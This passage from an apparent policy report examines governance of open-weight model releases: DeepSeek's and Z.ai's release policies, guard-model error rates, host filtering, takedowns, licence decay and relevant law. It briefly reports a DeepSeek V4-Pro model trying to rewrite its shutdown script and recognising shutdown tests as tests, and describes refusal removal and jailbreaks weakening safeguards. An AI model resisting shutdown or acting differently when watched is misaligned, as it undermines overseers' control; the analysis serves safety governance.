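The four kinds describe computing skill and resources, but not knowledge of the subject. Zhang's six-attribute scheme separates subject knowledge from technical skill. A trained virologist who can only use a chat window would be an ordinary user in Tse and colleagues' scheme, yet might get more dangerous help from a model than a skilled programmer who knows no biology.

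#### Hardware and compressed copies

For now, hardware is a barrier to running very large open models at home. Storing Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, a common precision, would take 5.6 terabytes of memory, while a good home graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes. Compression stores each weight less precisely, which saves memory but usually lowers quality. Even at 4 bits per weight, the model would need 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer has.

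Compression makes much more difference to smaller models. One with 30 billion weights shrinks from 60 gigabytes to 15, which fits on a single home graphics card. Gomes cites the compressed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which people can download for their own machines, as a sign that access no longer depends on owning powerful hardware. That is true of Qwen's smaller models, but not yet of the largest models from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

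The barrier also gets lower every year. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Small models are improving too, so an ability that needs a rack of servers this year may need only a desktop computer in a few years. Attackers can also rent hardware from many companies. Renting leaves an account and a payment record, but a company that rents out general-purpose machines may not know which model a customer is running.

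#### One modified copy for everyone

Tse and colleagues emphasise that the four kinds of user affect each other, since a professional team can remove a model's refusals once and publish the result for ordinary users. If the model is small, those users then face no further obstacle to running it privately. If it is very large, they no longer need skill, but they still need the hardware unless a host offers the modified copy as a service. The danger from very large models therefore depends heavily on whether hosts agree to run modified copies.

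### Small additions over many releases

Total risk can become dangerous even when developers judge each release by its marginal risk. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available, and every developer considers one point acceptable. After ten releases the chance has risen by ten points, although no developer approved an increase that large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that increases which look acceptable one at a time can add up to a substantial rise in total risk.

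This happens because each release becomes part of the next one's baseline. When one company publishes a model, its competitors can truthfully say that attackers already have something nearly as good. Comparing a release with closed models has the same effect, since those keep improving too.

The best open-weight score on ExploitBench, which tests building browser exploits, more than doubled between GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. Both models, and Kimi K3 in between, were still well behind the leading closed models, so each developer could have said that a more capable model already existed.

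One remedy is to also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the start of 2025. This would show the total increase, but the baseline would become less realistic over time as defences improve and old flaws disappear. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and reconsider what they are willing to release.

Even a developer that understands the total risk may have little reason to hold back alone. If a competitor will publish a similar model next month, withholding one delays the harm by a month and gives up the benefits. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues on similar grounds that the United States should build safer open-weight models, since most of the capable ones are Chinese and people will use them anyway. The reasoning is sound for any one developer,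 but if every developer follows it, the total risk keeps rising. A month's delay also helps people who are still fixing their software.

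## Deciding whether and how to release weights

A developer that finds a problem before releasing the weights can retrain the model, delay the release or offer the model only as a service. None of these steps affects copies that people have already downloaded. The developer therefore has full control only until release, and most of the evidence for its decision comes from the tests it runs beforehand.

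### What a test before release has to cover

A model can behave very differently on the developer's service, as an unmodified download, and after someone has altered it. In Agarwal's audit, Kimi K3 refused fewer unsafe prompts without Moonshot's filter, and OpenAI's altered copy of gpt-oss refused almost nothing. A developer that tests only its own service knows little about how the model will behave on other people's machines.

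Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it with further training. They point out that ordinary tests, in which testers send requests and read the replies, give only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. To get closer to the worst case, the developer has to attack a copy of its model by changing the weights, then measure what the copy can do. Even then, the result shows only what one team managed in the time it had.

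Training the copy to get better at a dangerous task takes far more resources than removing its refusals. But a developer that skips the training could miss most of what people could do with the weights, as the jump in hacking scores from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools or method of release. Under that rule, Z.ai could not have relied on GLM-5.2's test results when it released GLM-5.3. A company that has run a model safely on its own servers for months would have to test it again before publishing the weights.

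Outside auditors need the weights to test a model properly. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were public, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could test. CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2, but they were already public by then.

A developer that tests only at the end of training may have few good remedies if the model fails. Filtering the training data, the most durable safeguard so far, can require restarting training. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest estimating before training how much more dangerous the finished model would be without its safeguards, and considering this when deciding how large to make it.

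### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes it in detail. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). A model's tendencies matter a great deal for loss of control, because a model that could deceive people is less worrying if it shows no inclination to. They matter less for misuse of open weights, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to behave differently.

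DeepSeek approves hosting and open weights separately because the available protections depend on how people access the model. It might approve a model for its website, where filters can block requests, but refuse to publish the weights.

DeepSeek's "guardrail-free" test switches off the filters on its servers but leaves the model's refusal training in place, so it measures what someone gets by downloading the weights and running them unchanged. Press accounts of the policy don't describe testing a retrained copy. If DeepSeek doesn't test one, it could approve a model that reliably refuses harmful requests as released but becomes dangerous after a few steps of fine-tuning.

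#### Three levels

DeepSeek assigns each candidate model to one of three levels by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. As an invented example, suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of hacking ability, the best closed model scores 70, and DeepSeek's three candidates score 38, 55 and 72.

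| Candidate's score | Level | Why | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| 55 | L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the best closed one | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a guardrail-free test, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
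| 72 | L3 | At least as strong as the best closed model | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is how far the model's remaining risk is from that line. For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prioritize safeguards that still work after release. This is sensible because its server filters won't cover copies of the model that other people run.

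TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek sets the level separately for each risk area and doesn't use overall rankings. A model could be L1 in biology and L3 in hacking, and the L3 conditions would then apply to its weights. This is a good feature because a model with an unremarkable average can still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

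#### How each release moves the line

If DeepSeek publishes the model that scored 55, that model becomes the new open-weight reference. A candidate that scores 50 would have been L2 before the release, but is now L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. Taken alone, this is reasonable, because anyone who wanted such a model could download the stronger one instead.

Small additions to risk accumulate when the committee approves several L2 models in a row. If they score 60, 65 and 69, each is only a little stronger than the one before and still weaker than the best closed model. But the best open-weight score has risen from 40 to 69, and every model below 69 now counts as L1.

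Rivals' releases can also change a candidate's level. If Moonshot published a model that scored 65, a DeepSeek candidate at 60 would drop from L2 to L1, even though DeepSeek's committee had approved nothing. If an American company launched a closed model that scored 85, a candidate at 72 would drop from L3 to L2.

The closed reference could also stop improving for a while. Liu reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work. If American closed developers slow down and DeepSeek doesn't, more of DeepSeek's candidates will reach L3, which could make its policy stricter.

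The red lines should limit this drift, since an unacceptable outcome doesn't become acceptable because a competitor has released something. DeepSeek also says it will record each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk. But the policy seems to require a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If a careless rival published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could treat a slightly weaker model of its own as L1 and release it under the standard procedure. Requiring the analysis for every model that comes close to a red line, whatever its level, would fix this.

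#### Who decides, and what outsiders can see

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. The teams that run the safety tests must be independent of those that manage releases. This separation should help keep commercial pressure from influencing the test results, but the committee that acts on those results is made up of employees, some of whom have good reasons to want a release.

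DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable. *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (魏, 2026) lists pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability among the company's options. Removal is the least dependable, because methods that act on a finished model tend to hide knowledge rather than delete it. DeepSeek would have to attack the modified model to check whether the removal had worked. Keeping the model as a hosted service would often be safer.

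DeepSeek promises that the model card for each release will list the risk areas tested, summarise the results (including those of outside testers) and give the reasons for publishing. This would be a marked improvement in an industry that has published safety results for few of its models. The company has also shown some willingness to let outsiders report unflattering results. 程 says DeepSeek commissioned the assessment of one of its V4-Pro models that Concordia AI published on 25 November. This appears to be the assessment in which the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script.

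But DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analysis for L3 models, so outsiders would have to trust the company's judgment on the releases where a mistake would matter most. Liu also questions whether companies will keep commitments they set for themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy is too new to tell whether it will.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

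When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Axios reports that Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. Vetted security partners tried the model first in controlled settings, and Z.ai then offered wider access through its own service. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

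The most direct benefit was more time for defenders. A security partner that used GLM-5.3 to find a serious software flaw on the first day could warn the software's developer almost two weeks before everyone else could download the model, which may be enough time to write a fix. But open-weight models already trailed closed ones in hacking ability by about four to seven months, so the extra two weeks lengthened the warning period by only about 7 to 12%.

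There is little sign that the delay made the published weights harder to misuse. Anthropic's researchers still got past the model's safeguards more often than not, and the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Z.ai may have fixed other problems, and the model might have done worse without the extra work. To find out, someone would have to run the same tests on the versions from 14 and 28 August.

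The delay also wasn't much longer than an ordinary gap between launching a service and publishing weights. Moonshot had planned an 11-day gap for Kimi K3 that July. Because Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, it is unclear whether any test result would have led it to keep the weights private. A developer that intends to base its decision on test results would do better to announce which tests the model has to pass and leave the date open.

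*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best models for building exploits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best available. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the contrast is fair because a closed provider can keep checking who uses its strongest tools, while Z.ai's partners lost their special access once everyone else could download the model.

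Still, the delay set a useful precedent. A leading Chinese company publicly treated its model's hacking ability as a reason to wait, and it seems to have lost little by doing so.

### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework for open-weight releases, which sorts models into three zones.

A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model and for the modified copies people are likely to make. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and watch for reports of harm. This standard is stricter than a test that only switches off the server filters, because it also covers copies with the refusals removed.

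A model is in the yellow zone if its risks are tolerable only with extra protections from both the developer and the platforms that host it. The developer can release it in stages, limit access to vetted researchers or approved users, or offer it as a service while deciding whether to release the weights.

If the model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again. If the developer discovers the problem only after publishing the weights, it has to rely on hosts, model-sharing sites and society at large to limit the harm.

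Tse and colleagues set no numerical boundaries between the zones. They ask developers to weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could cope. They argue that the limit on dangerous capabilities should be lower for open weights than for a hosted service, because the developer can't screen users or watch what they do. This reasoning is sound, but without numerical boundaries, two careful companies could put the same model in different zones, and a company in a hurry could choose the more convenient one.

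The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights because most of its protections depend on control over access. A staged release that ends with full publication has the same final result as publishing everything on the first day. The stages are worthwhile only if the developer learns something that could change its decision, or if defenders use the time to prepare. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't show that anything learned during the two weeks made its risks acceptable for unrestricted download.

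The framework also leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. DeepSeek includes it among its four risk areas. The difference matters little for misuse, but a model that passed Z.ai and Concordia AI's open-weight checks might still need more tests under DeepSeek's policy.

### An American comparison

American developers have considered staged release too. Tse and colleagues cite multiple sources for the idea that opening access gradually lets developers and defenders see how people use a model at each step. One of them is *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026.

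OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss in 2025. It trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as its researchers could make them, checked whether they reached a level of danger set in advance, and then made a single decision about whether to release the weights.

| | Who decides | What the developer publishes | What happens if the model fails | Whether rivals' releases weaken the commitment |
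|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | DeepSeek, with its ethics committee's approval from L2 upwards | Summary of results and reasons for release, but not necessarily the safety margin | No release; DeepSeek may pause, change version or remove a capability | Yes, because they move the levels; the red lines should be more stable |
| Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Hacking scores and a model card | Unclear, since Z.ai gave a release period in advance | The delay applied to one model, so there was no lasting commitment |
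| Z.ai and Concordia AI's framework | Each developer, ideally with outside audits | Model card, technical report and test data | Suspension of the release in the red zone | Partly, because models well below the best closed ones need fewer checks |
| OpenAI's release of gpt-oss | OpenAI, after a review by its safety advisory group | Model card and a paper on the altered copies | Not put to the test, because gpt-oss stayed below the High level | Partly, because OpenAI also compared it with rivals' open-weight models |

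One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that the company tested altered copies as well as the released model without filters, and published enough detail for outsiders to criticise the work. Another is that the High level does not change when a competitor publishes a stronger model. However, OpenAI can change its own framework, and the comparison with Chinese models still influenced how much risk the release seemed to add.

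Under a fixed limit, though, a developer may have to withhold a model even when a rival has already published an equally dangerous one. DeepSeek's levels take this into account, but the standard they set gets looser with every release. A developer could combine the two approaches by using comparisons with rivals to decide how much testing a model needs, while keeping a fixed limit on the harm it is willing to make possible.

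Each developer would still judge its own product. None of these four approaches gives an outside body the power to stop a release, though the law may impose separate duties.

### What a licence can enforce

A developer that publishes weights can attach conditions to their use. GLM-5.3's licence lets people run, modify and commercially use the model, with one condition for very large hosts. The Italian company noze explains in *GLM-5.3* that the condition applies to a business that lets others run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over how it works. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

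Z.ai could realistically enforce this because few companies are that large, and one that openly sells access to GLM-5.3 is easy to identify and has a lot to lose from a lawsuit. The review could lead such a host to add filters that protect many users.

But the condition covers the hosts that probably need it least. A cloud company with $50 billion in revenue most likely has security staff and checks its customers. A start-up with $20 million can offer the same model without a filter or a review, and so could a host that deliberately serves people banned elsewhere. If safety were the main purpose, it would make more sense to base the requirement on what a host offers and to whom than on its revenue. The threshold also gives Z.ai some power over large cloud companies, several of which develop competing models, so the condition may be partly commercial.

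The licence is even less effective against private misuse. To enforce it, Z.ai would have to learn of the breach, identify the person and find a court with power over them. If the person runs a private copy, Z.ai would usually not learn of the breach. The licence is also unlikely to deter someone who is already willing to commit a crime such as breaking into a bank's network.

Conditions can also disappear as people modify and share a model. Tse and colleagues cite research that found that restrictions on a model don't reliably carry over to modified versions uploaded by others. The original terms may still apply legally, but someone who downloads a modified copy may never see them.

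DeepSeek's use of licences is harder to interpret. 程 reports that its licence and acceptable-use terms cover the dangers listed in its policy, while ChinaTechNews says it publishes weights mainly under the MIT licence. The standard MIT licence allows any use, so DeepSeek would need additional terms to forbid, for example, using a downloaded model for hacking. Such a ban wouldn't stop a criminal, but it could influence a company that checks licence terms before building on a model.

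## What hosts and model-sharing sites can do

Hosts and model-sharing sites still have some control over an open-weight model after its developer has lost control, but each can see and stop different things.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host that runs the model | Accounts, payments, requests and answers | One answer, or everything a user does on the service | The same user on another host or with a private copy |
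| Site that distributes weights | Who uploaded a file, its description and its download count | New downloads from that site | What people do with copies they already have |
| Person running a copy at home | Everything they do with the model | Their own use | Everyone else's copy |

A company can both host models and run a model-sharing site. Hugging Face, for example, distributes weights and also runs models as a service. The LAMEHUG malware accessed Alibaba's Qwen through that service.

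### Filters around a hosted model

Most chatbot filters are language models called guard models, which label text as safe or harmful. The host runs a guard model alongside the main model to filter its inputs, its outputs or both.

Alibaba publishes a family of guard models called Qwen3Guard. *Prefix Probing* (2025) gives their sizes as 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights and says Alibaba trained them on about 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. They are much smaller than the largest chat models, so checking every message adds little to a host's costs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead judges text against a policy that the host writes and, as *AprielGuard* (2025) points out, has no default policy. A company serving penetration testers could allow exploits, for example, while a homework app using the same guard could ban them.

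Where a host places the filter also matters. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared input filters, output filters and both together on 1,250 conversations about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, and on 5,654 prompts from a public collection. An output filter alone gave users the most safe and relevant answers, while adding an input filter reduced their exposure to harmful text. The output filter did well partly because the main model safely handled many requests that an input filter would have blocked.

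That advantage would probably shrink if a host ran a model with its refusals removed. Hu and colleagues tested OpenAI models that had their safety training, so the filter had relatively few harmful answers to catch. Without that training, the filter would have far more to catch. An output filter also acts too late if an AI agent has already carried out a command, so it is a poor defence against hacking on its own.

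### How often guard models are wrong

A guard model can raise a false alarm on harmless text or miss harmful text. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured both errors for several guards on identical items:

| Guard model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard, from Ai2 | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Nvidia's Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% |
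| General-purpose language models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma rarely flagged harmless content but missed half of the harmful material. WildGuard missed much less but raised more than three times as many false alarms. A host can often make the same trade-off with a single guard by changing the confidence threshold for flagging content. In *ExpGuard* (2026), which tests guards on specialised subjects, Llama Guard 3 caught an average of 35.5% of harmful prompts with false alarms held to 1%, and 50.6% with false alarms held to 5%.

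A guard's results also vary widely from one test to another. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, reports that Llama Guard 4 missed between 16% and 69% of harmful items across three test sets. Llama Guard 3 caught 71% of 4,417 attacks in English but only about 60% of the same attacks in Russian. A host with users in many countries therefore can't rely on an English score. Some operators build filters for local use, such as *LionGuard 2* (2025), which the Singapore government uses to catch unsafe text containing local slang.

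Comparisons of the newer guards are less complete. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists average benchmark scores of 83.57 for both the 4-billion and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3Guard, and 80.92 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Doubling Qwen3Guard's size apparently didn't improve its average on those tests. Guards with similar scores can also intervene at different rates. In *Exstill* (2026), a new guard came within about one point of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3Guard at recognising harm, but flagged less than half as many items on another test set.

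### Why most flagged users may be innocent

The small input guard described in *HaloGuard 2.0* catches 90.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless ones. On its benchmarks, 91.8% of its flags were correct. Going by those figures, roughly a third of the benchmark requests were harmful, a far larger share than an ordinary host would expect.

Suppose 100 of a host's 100,000 users want to misuse the model, and each user sends one request. The guard flags about 91 of the misusers and 4,296 of the other 99,900 users. About 98% of the flagged users are innocent, even though the guard's error rates haven't changed.

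A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. With Llama Guard 3's figures at a 1% false-alarm rate, the host would flag 999 innocent users and about 36 misusers. About 97% of the flagged users would still be innocent, and the host would miss almost two-thirds of the misusers.

The host might instead suspend users only after repeated flags. If an innocent user sends 20 requests, each with an independent 4.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58%. The chance of three or more is about 5%, so a three-flag rule would still suspend roughly 5,200 innocent users. False alarms also aren't really independent. A nurse who often asks about overdoses may trigger the filter every day, while most people never do.

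Hosts can reduce false alarms by sending flagged requests to a second, more careful check. If that check cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, about 215 innocent users and 81 misusers would still be flagged. Misusers would then make up more than a quarter of flagged users, up from 2%. The improvement would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes.

A host can reasonably block one answer on weak evidence, because an innocent user can rephrase the question, but closing an account on the same evidence is much harder to justify. Hosts can also replace a flagged answer instead of blocking it. Hu and colleagues had another model rewrite flagged answers and then checked the rewrites. This recovered most of the blocked conversations without increasing the number of harmful answers shown in their sample, but some rewrites left out support information that could matter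 to a person's safety.

### Accounts, logs and suspension

To find patterns that no single message would reveal, a host needs to keep logs and have a person or program compare them. LAMEHUG requested routine commands, and a guard model could easily have mistaken each request for ordinary system administration. The same request from computers in several unrelated organisations would look more suspicious.

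If a host asks only for an email address, a suspended user can open a new account within minutes. Requiring a verified payment method or proof of employment makes this harder. It also lets the host give a known security team or biology laboratory more freedom than an anonymous user. These checks cost money and put off some legitimate customers. If the host also keeps logs, somebody could steal the private conversations in them.

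Suspension has clear limits when many companies offer the same model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 hosts they sampled offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1 in late 2025. If 22 of those hosts had excellent safeguards, a determined misuser could still go to the one that didn't. Hosts could share warnings about serious cases, but unless they agreed on minimum standards, a careless host could attract the customers that the others had turned away.

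Even so, a filter can stop people who give up after a refusal. Tse and colleagues say guard models help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users.

### The same weights on different hosts

Two hosts can advertise the same model but provide noticeably different services. Li and colleagues found differences in speed, the length of text the model could handle, and how the services reported errors. They didn't measure harmful answers, but they list filters and compression among what can vary. They also cite a method for testing whether a host is serving the model it advertises, since the host may have compressed or further trained it.

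Chinese political censorship is a clear example of how much a host's software can change a model's answers. *R1dacted* (2025) found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B showed little censorship when the researchers ran it themselves, but the company's web chat was much stricter. We can't tell from that result how either version would respond to a request for weapons instructions. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 is more relevant to misuse because it compared refusals of unsafe prompts on two hosts.

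Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that jailbreaks which testers adapted as they went lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Adding guardrails raised its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The assessment compared one model with and without guardrails, not two competing hosts, but the results suggest that a host's choice of safeguards can make a large difference to someone attempting misuse.

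The same assessment's shutdown-script figures, 40% without guardrails and 12% with them, can't be used to estimate how many hacking or weapons requests a filter would stop. They are also hard to apply to ordinary use, because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised shutdown tests as tests.

### Rules, gates and takedowns

A model-sharing site receives a model's files but not users' conversations with it, so it has to judge the model mainly by its name, description and reported behaviour. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual material involving minors and sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows. These rules are hard to enforce because an uploader can leave a model's purpose out of its description. Casper and colleagues note that sites like Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their policies.

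Testing every file would be a large job. Hugging Face had more than 2.1 million public model repositories in October 2025. If each took one minute to test, a single machine would need about four years, and 100 machines about 15 days. Large models take much longer than a minute just to load, and new files arrive all the time. A site could more realistically test popular models and those that users report.

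*When Models Meet Users* (2026) describes how some uploaders on Hugging Face require people to apply for access before downloading their models. The uploader can approve each applicant or let the site approve everyone who supplies contact details. Automatic approval does little more than record who asked. Individual approval can keep out strangers, but only until an approved person shares the files. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly.

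Takedowns have the same weakness. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of a language model that its maker had trained on abusive posts from an internet forum, but this had no effect on copies people had already saved. In August 2024 the American company Runway removed a popular image model from its Hugging Face page, but other users still had the files and made them available again. The removal mainly inconvenienced people whose software downloaded the model from its old address.

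The largest removal of image models came after one site banned models depicting real people in May 2025. Many copies survived on other sites, but casual users, such as a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate, may have given up when the models became harder to find. Nobody knows how many did, but the ban probably achieved more than the number of surviving copies suggests.

Sites can make re-uploading harder by automatically blocking exact copies of a file they have removed. They can also stop recommending a model, hide it from search or suspend the uploader. Cooperation between sites matters because a model that one site removes can remain popular on another. Alibaba runs ModelScope and also publishes many of the models on it, so an Alibaba employee deciding whether to remove a Qwen model would be judging the company's own product.

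### How use restrictions disappear

Licence terms are also harder for sites to enforce when modified models no longer include them. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2,142,823 repositories on Hugging Face and traced more than a million links between models and the models people made from them. They started with 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions, then checked 133,812 descendants for public evidence of such restrictions.

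The share of models showing evidence of a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. Suppose a developer forbids the use of its model for surveillance. One person fine-tunes the model on medical text, another compresses the result, and a third combines it with a different model. At the average rate, only about a fifth of models three steps away would still show a restriction.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from the public record which restrictions applied. This was possible for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then dropped to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. A site has little basis for enforcing the rules when a notice is missing, though its absence doesn't prove that anyone broke them.

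More licences are lost when developers put models into applications. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), AI-specific licences, many of which limit how people may use a model, were kept in only 4.2% of those cases.

Sites could automatically copy the original model's terms to every model made from it. Xu and colleagues found that this would need near-complete enforcement to help much, because many models descend from one with no stated terms, which leaves nothing to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare the terms worked better, even with moderate enforcement. Hugging Face or ModelScope could add this requirement to their upload forms, though it would mostly help businesses that want to follow the rules.

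### Watermarks and tracing a model's ancestry

Sites and investigators can sometimes identify a model even when its description is missing or false. Watermarks can be placed in a model's output or in the model itself.

A host can add an output watermark, a hidden pattern in text, images or video, to everything its users generate. In text, the software can slightly favour certain words, creating a pattern that a detector can find in a long passage but a reader won't notice. Someone with a private copy of the model can turn this kind of watermark off, because it often depends on the software that runs the model and not on the weights. A scam email may also be too short for reliable detection.

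A model watermark is part of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe some watermarks that give the model an unusual behaviour its maker can later check for, and others that add a faint pattern to the weights' values. Some are meant to survive later changes to the model. A developer could in principle put a different watermark in each approved applicant's copy, and so identify whose copy leaked. This would suit a gated release much better than one that allows anonymous downloads.

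Ancestry tracing can work even if the developer added no watermark. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so they still resemble the original's. Researchers have used these similarities to reconstruct family trees of models and to test whether two models were trained independently. If an unlabelled file turned out to descend from Qwen, a site could compare its answers with the original's to check whether someone had removed the refusals.

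Tracing could help with prevention mainly by letting a site find altered copies of a banned model before many people download them. Otherwise it is mostly useful to investigators, who need the suspect model or some of its output, so someone has usually shared or used the model already. Even a certain match may reveal little about the culprit, because if a model came from Qwen, anyone who ever downloaded Qwen could be responsible.

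Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat both watermarks and ancestry tracing with some effort, but argue that these still make anonymous misuse harder. The methods are likely to be most useful alongside other evidence. If police seized a computer containing an altered image model, for instance, tracing might connect the model to a particular upload, and the site's records might then identify the uploader. But if the offender altered the model privately and never shared it, there would be no upload to find.

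## What the law requires of developers, hosts and users

Tracing an altered model to its maker leads to a penalty only if the maker broke a law. Most of the relevant laws regulate companies that release a model or run a service. Others punish people for particular acts, such as sharing a sexual image of someone without their consent.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
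| China's Interim Measures on generative AI services | Companies offering a service to the public in mainland China | In force since August 2023 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Developers, service providers and users | Published in September 2026; not binding |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market | Apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
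| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images without consent, and platforms for users' content | Crimes since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online hosts and platforms | Fully in force since February 2024 |
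| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content | Duties on illegal content since March 2025 |
| Offence in England and Wales on AI tools for child abuse images | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies one | Created in 2026 |

### Chinese developers at home

China's Interim Measures cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public. DeepSeek therefore has to keep illegal content out of its own chatbot. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider also has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Another Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on DeepSeek's weights takes on these duties for its own service. The Measures set no separate test for publishing weights.

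A national standard translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) sets basic safety requirements for these services and took effect on 1 November 2025. An earlier official technical document, from 2024, gives an idea of the testing involved. Providers had to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those in a test. It could refuse no more than 5% of a second set of harmless questions. A model can do well on a question bank and still be easy to jailbreak, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results show.

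Webster considers China's rules for hosted services unusually well developed, especially on political censorship. He says the government could stop companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so it evidently didn't regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead it to restrict releases, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need in order to reach many people. He thinks hacking that threatens Chinese interests is more likely to do so.

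New legislation has not changed the legal position much so far. In October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described new Chinese export controls on AI as "not the end of open weight". An earlier issue found that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for AI developers. The same issue said China prefers to add AI provisions to existing laws rather than pass a single AI law, although legal experts have drafted such laws.

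#### The safety framework of September 2026

The most direct official guidance on open models comes from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee released the third version of its safety framework on 14 September, under the guidance of the national internet regulator. The committee had already responded to the worldwide spread of open-source models in the second version, from 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

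TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists two weaknesses of open models: people can remove, weaken or bypass their safety mechanisms, and nobody can fix every copy at once. It also criticises closed models because their safety rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to check and impossible for users to adjust, so it doesn't treat keeping weights private as the obvious remedy. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities of downloading a model, and specify prohibited uses.

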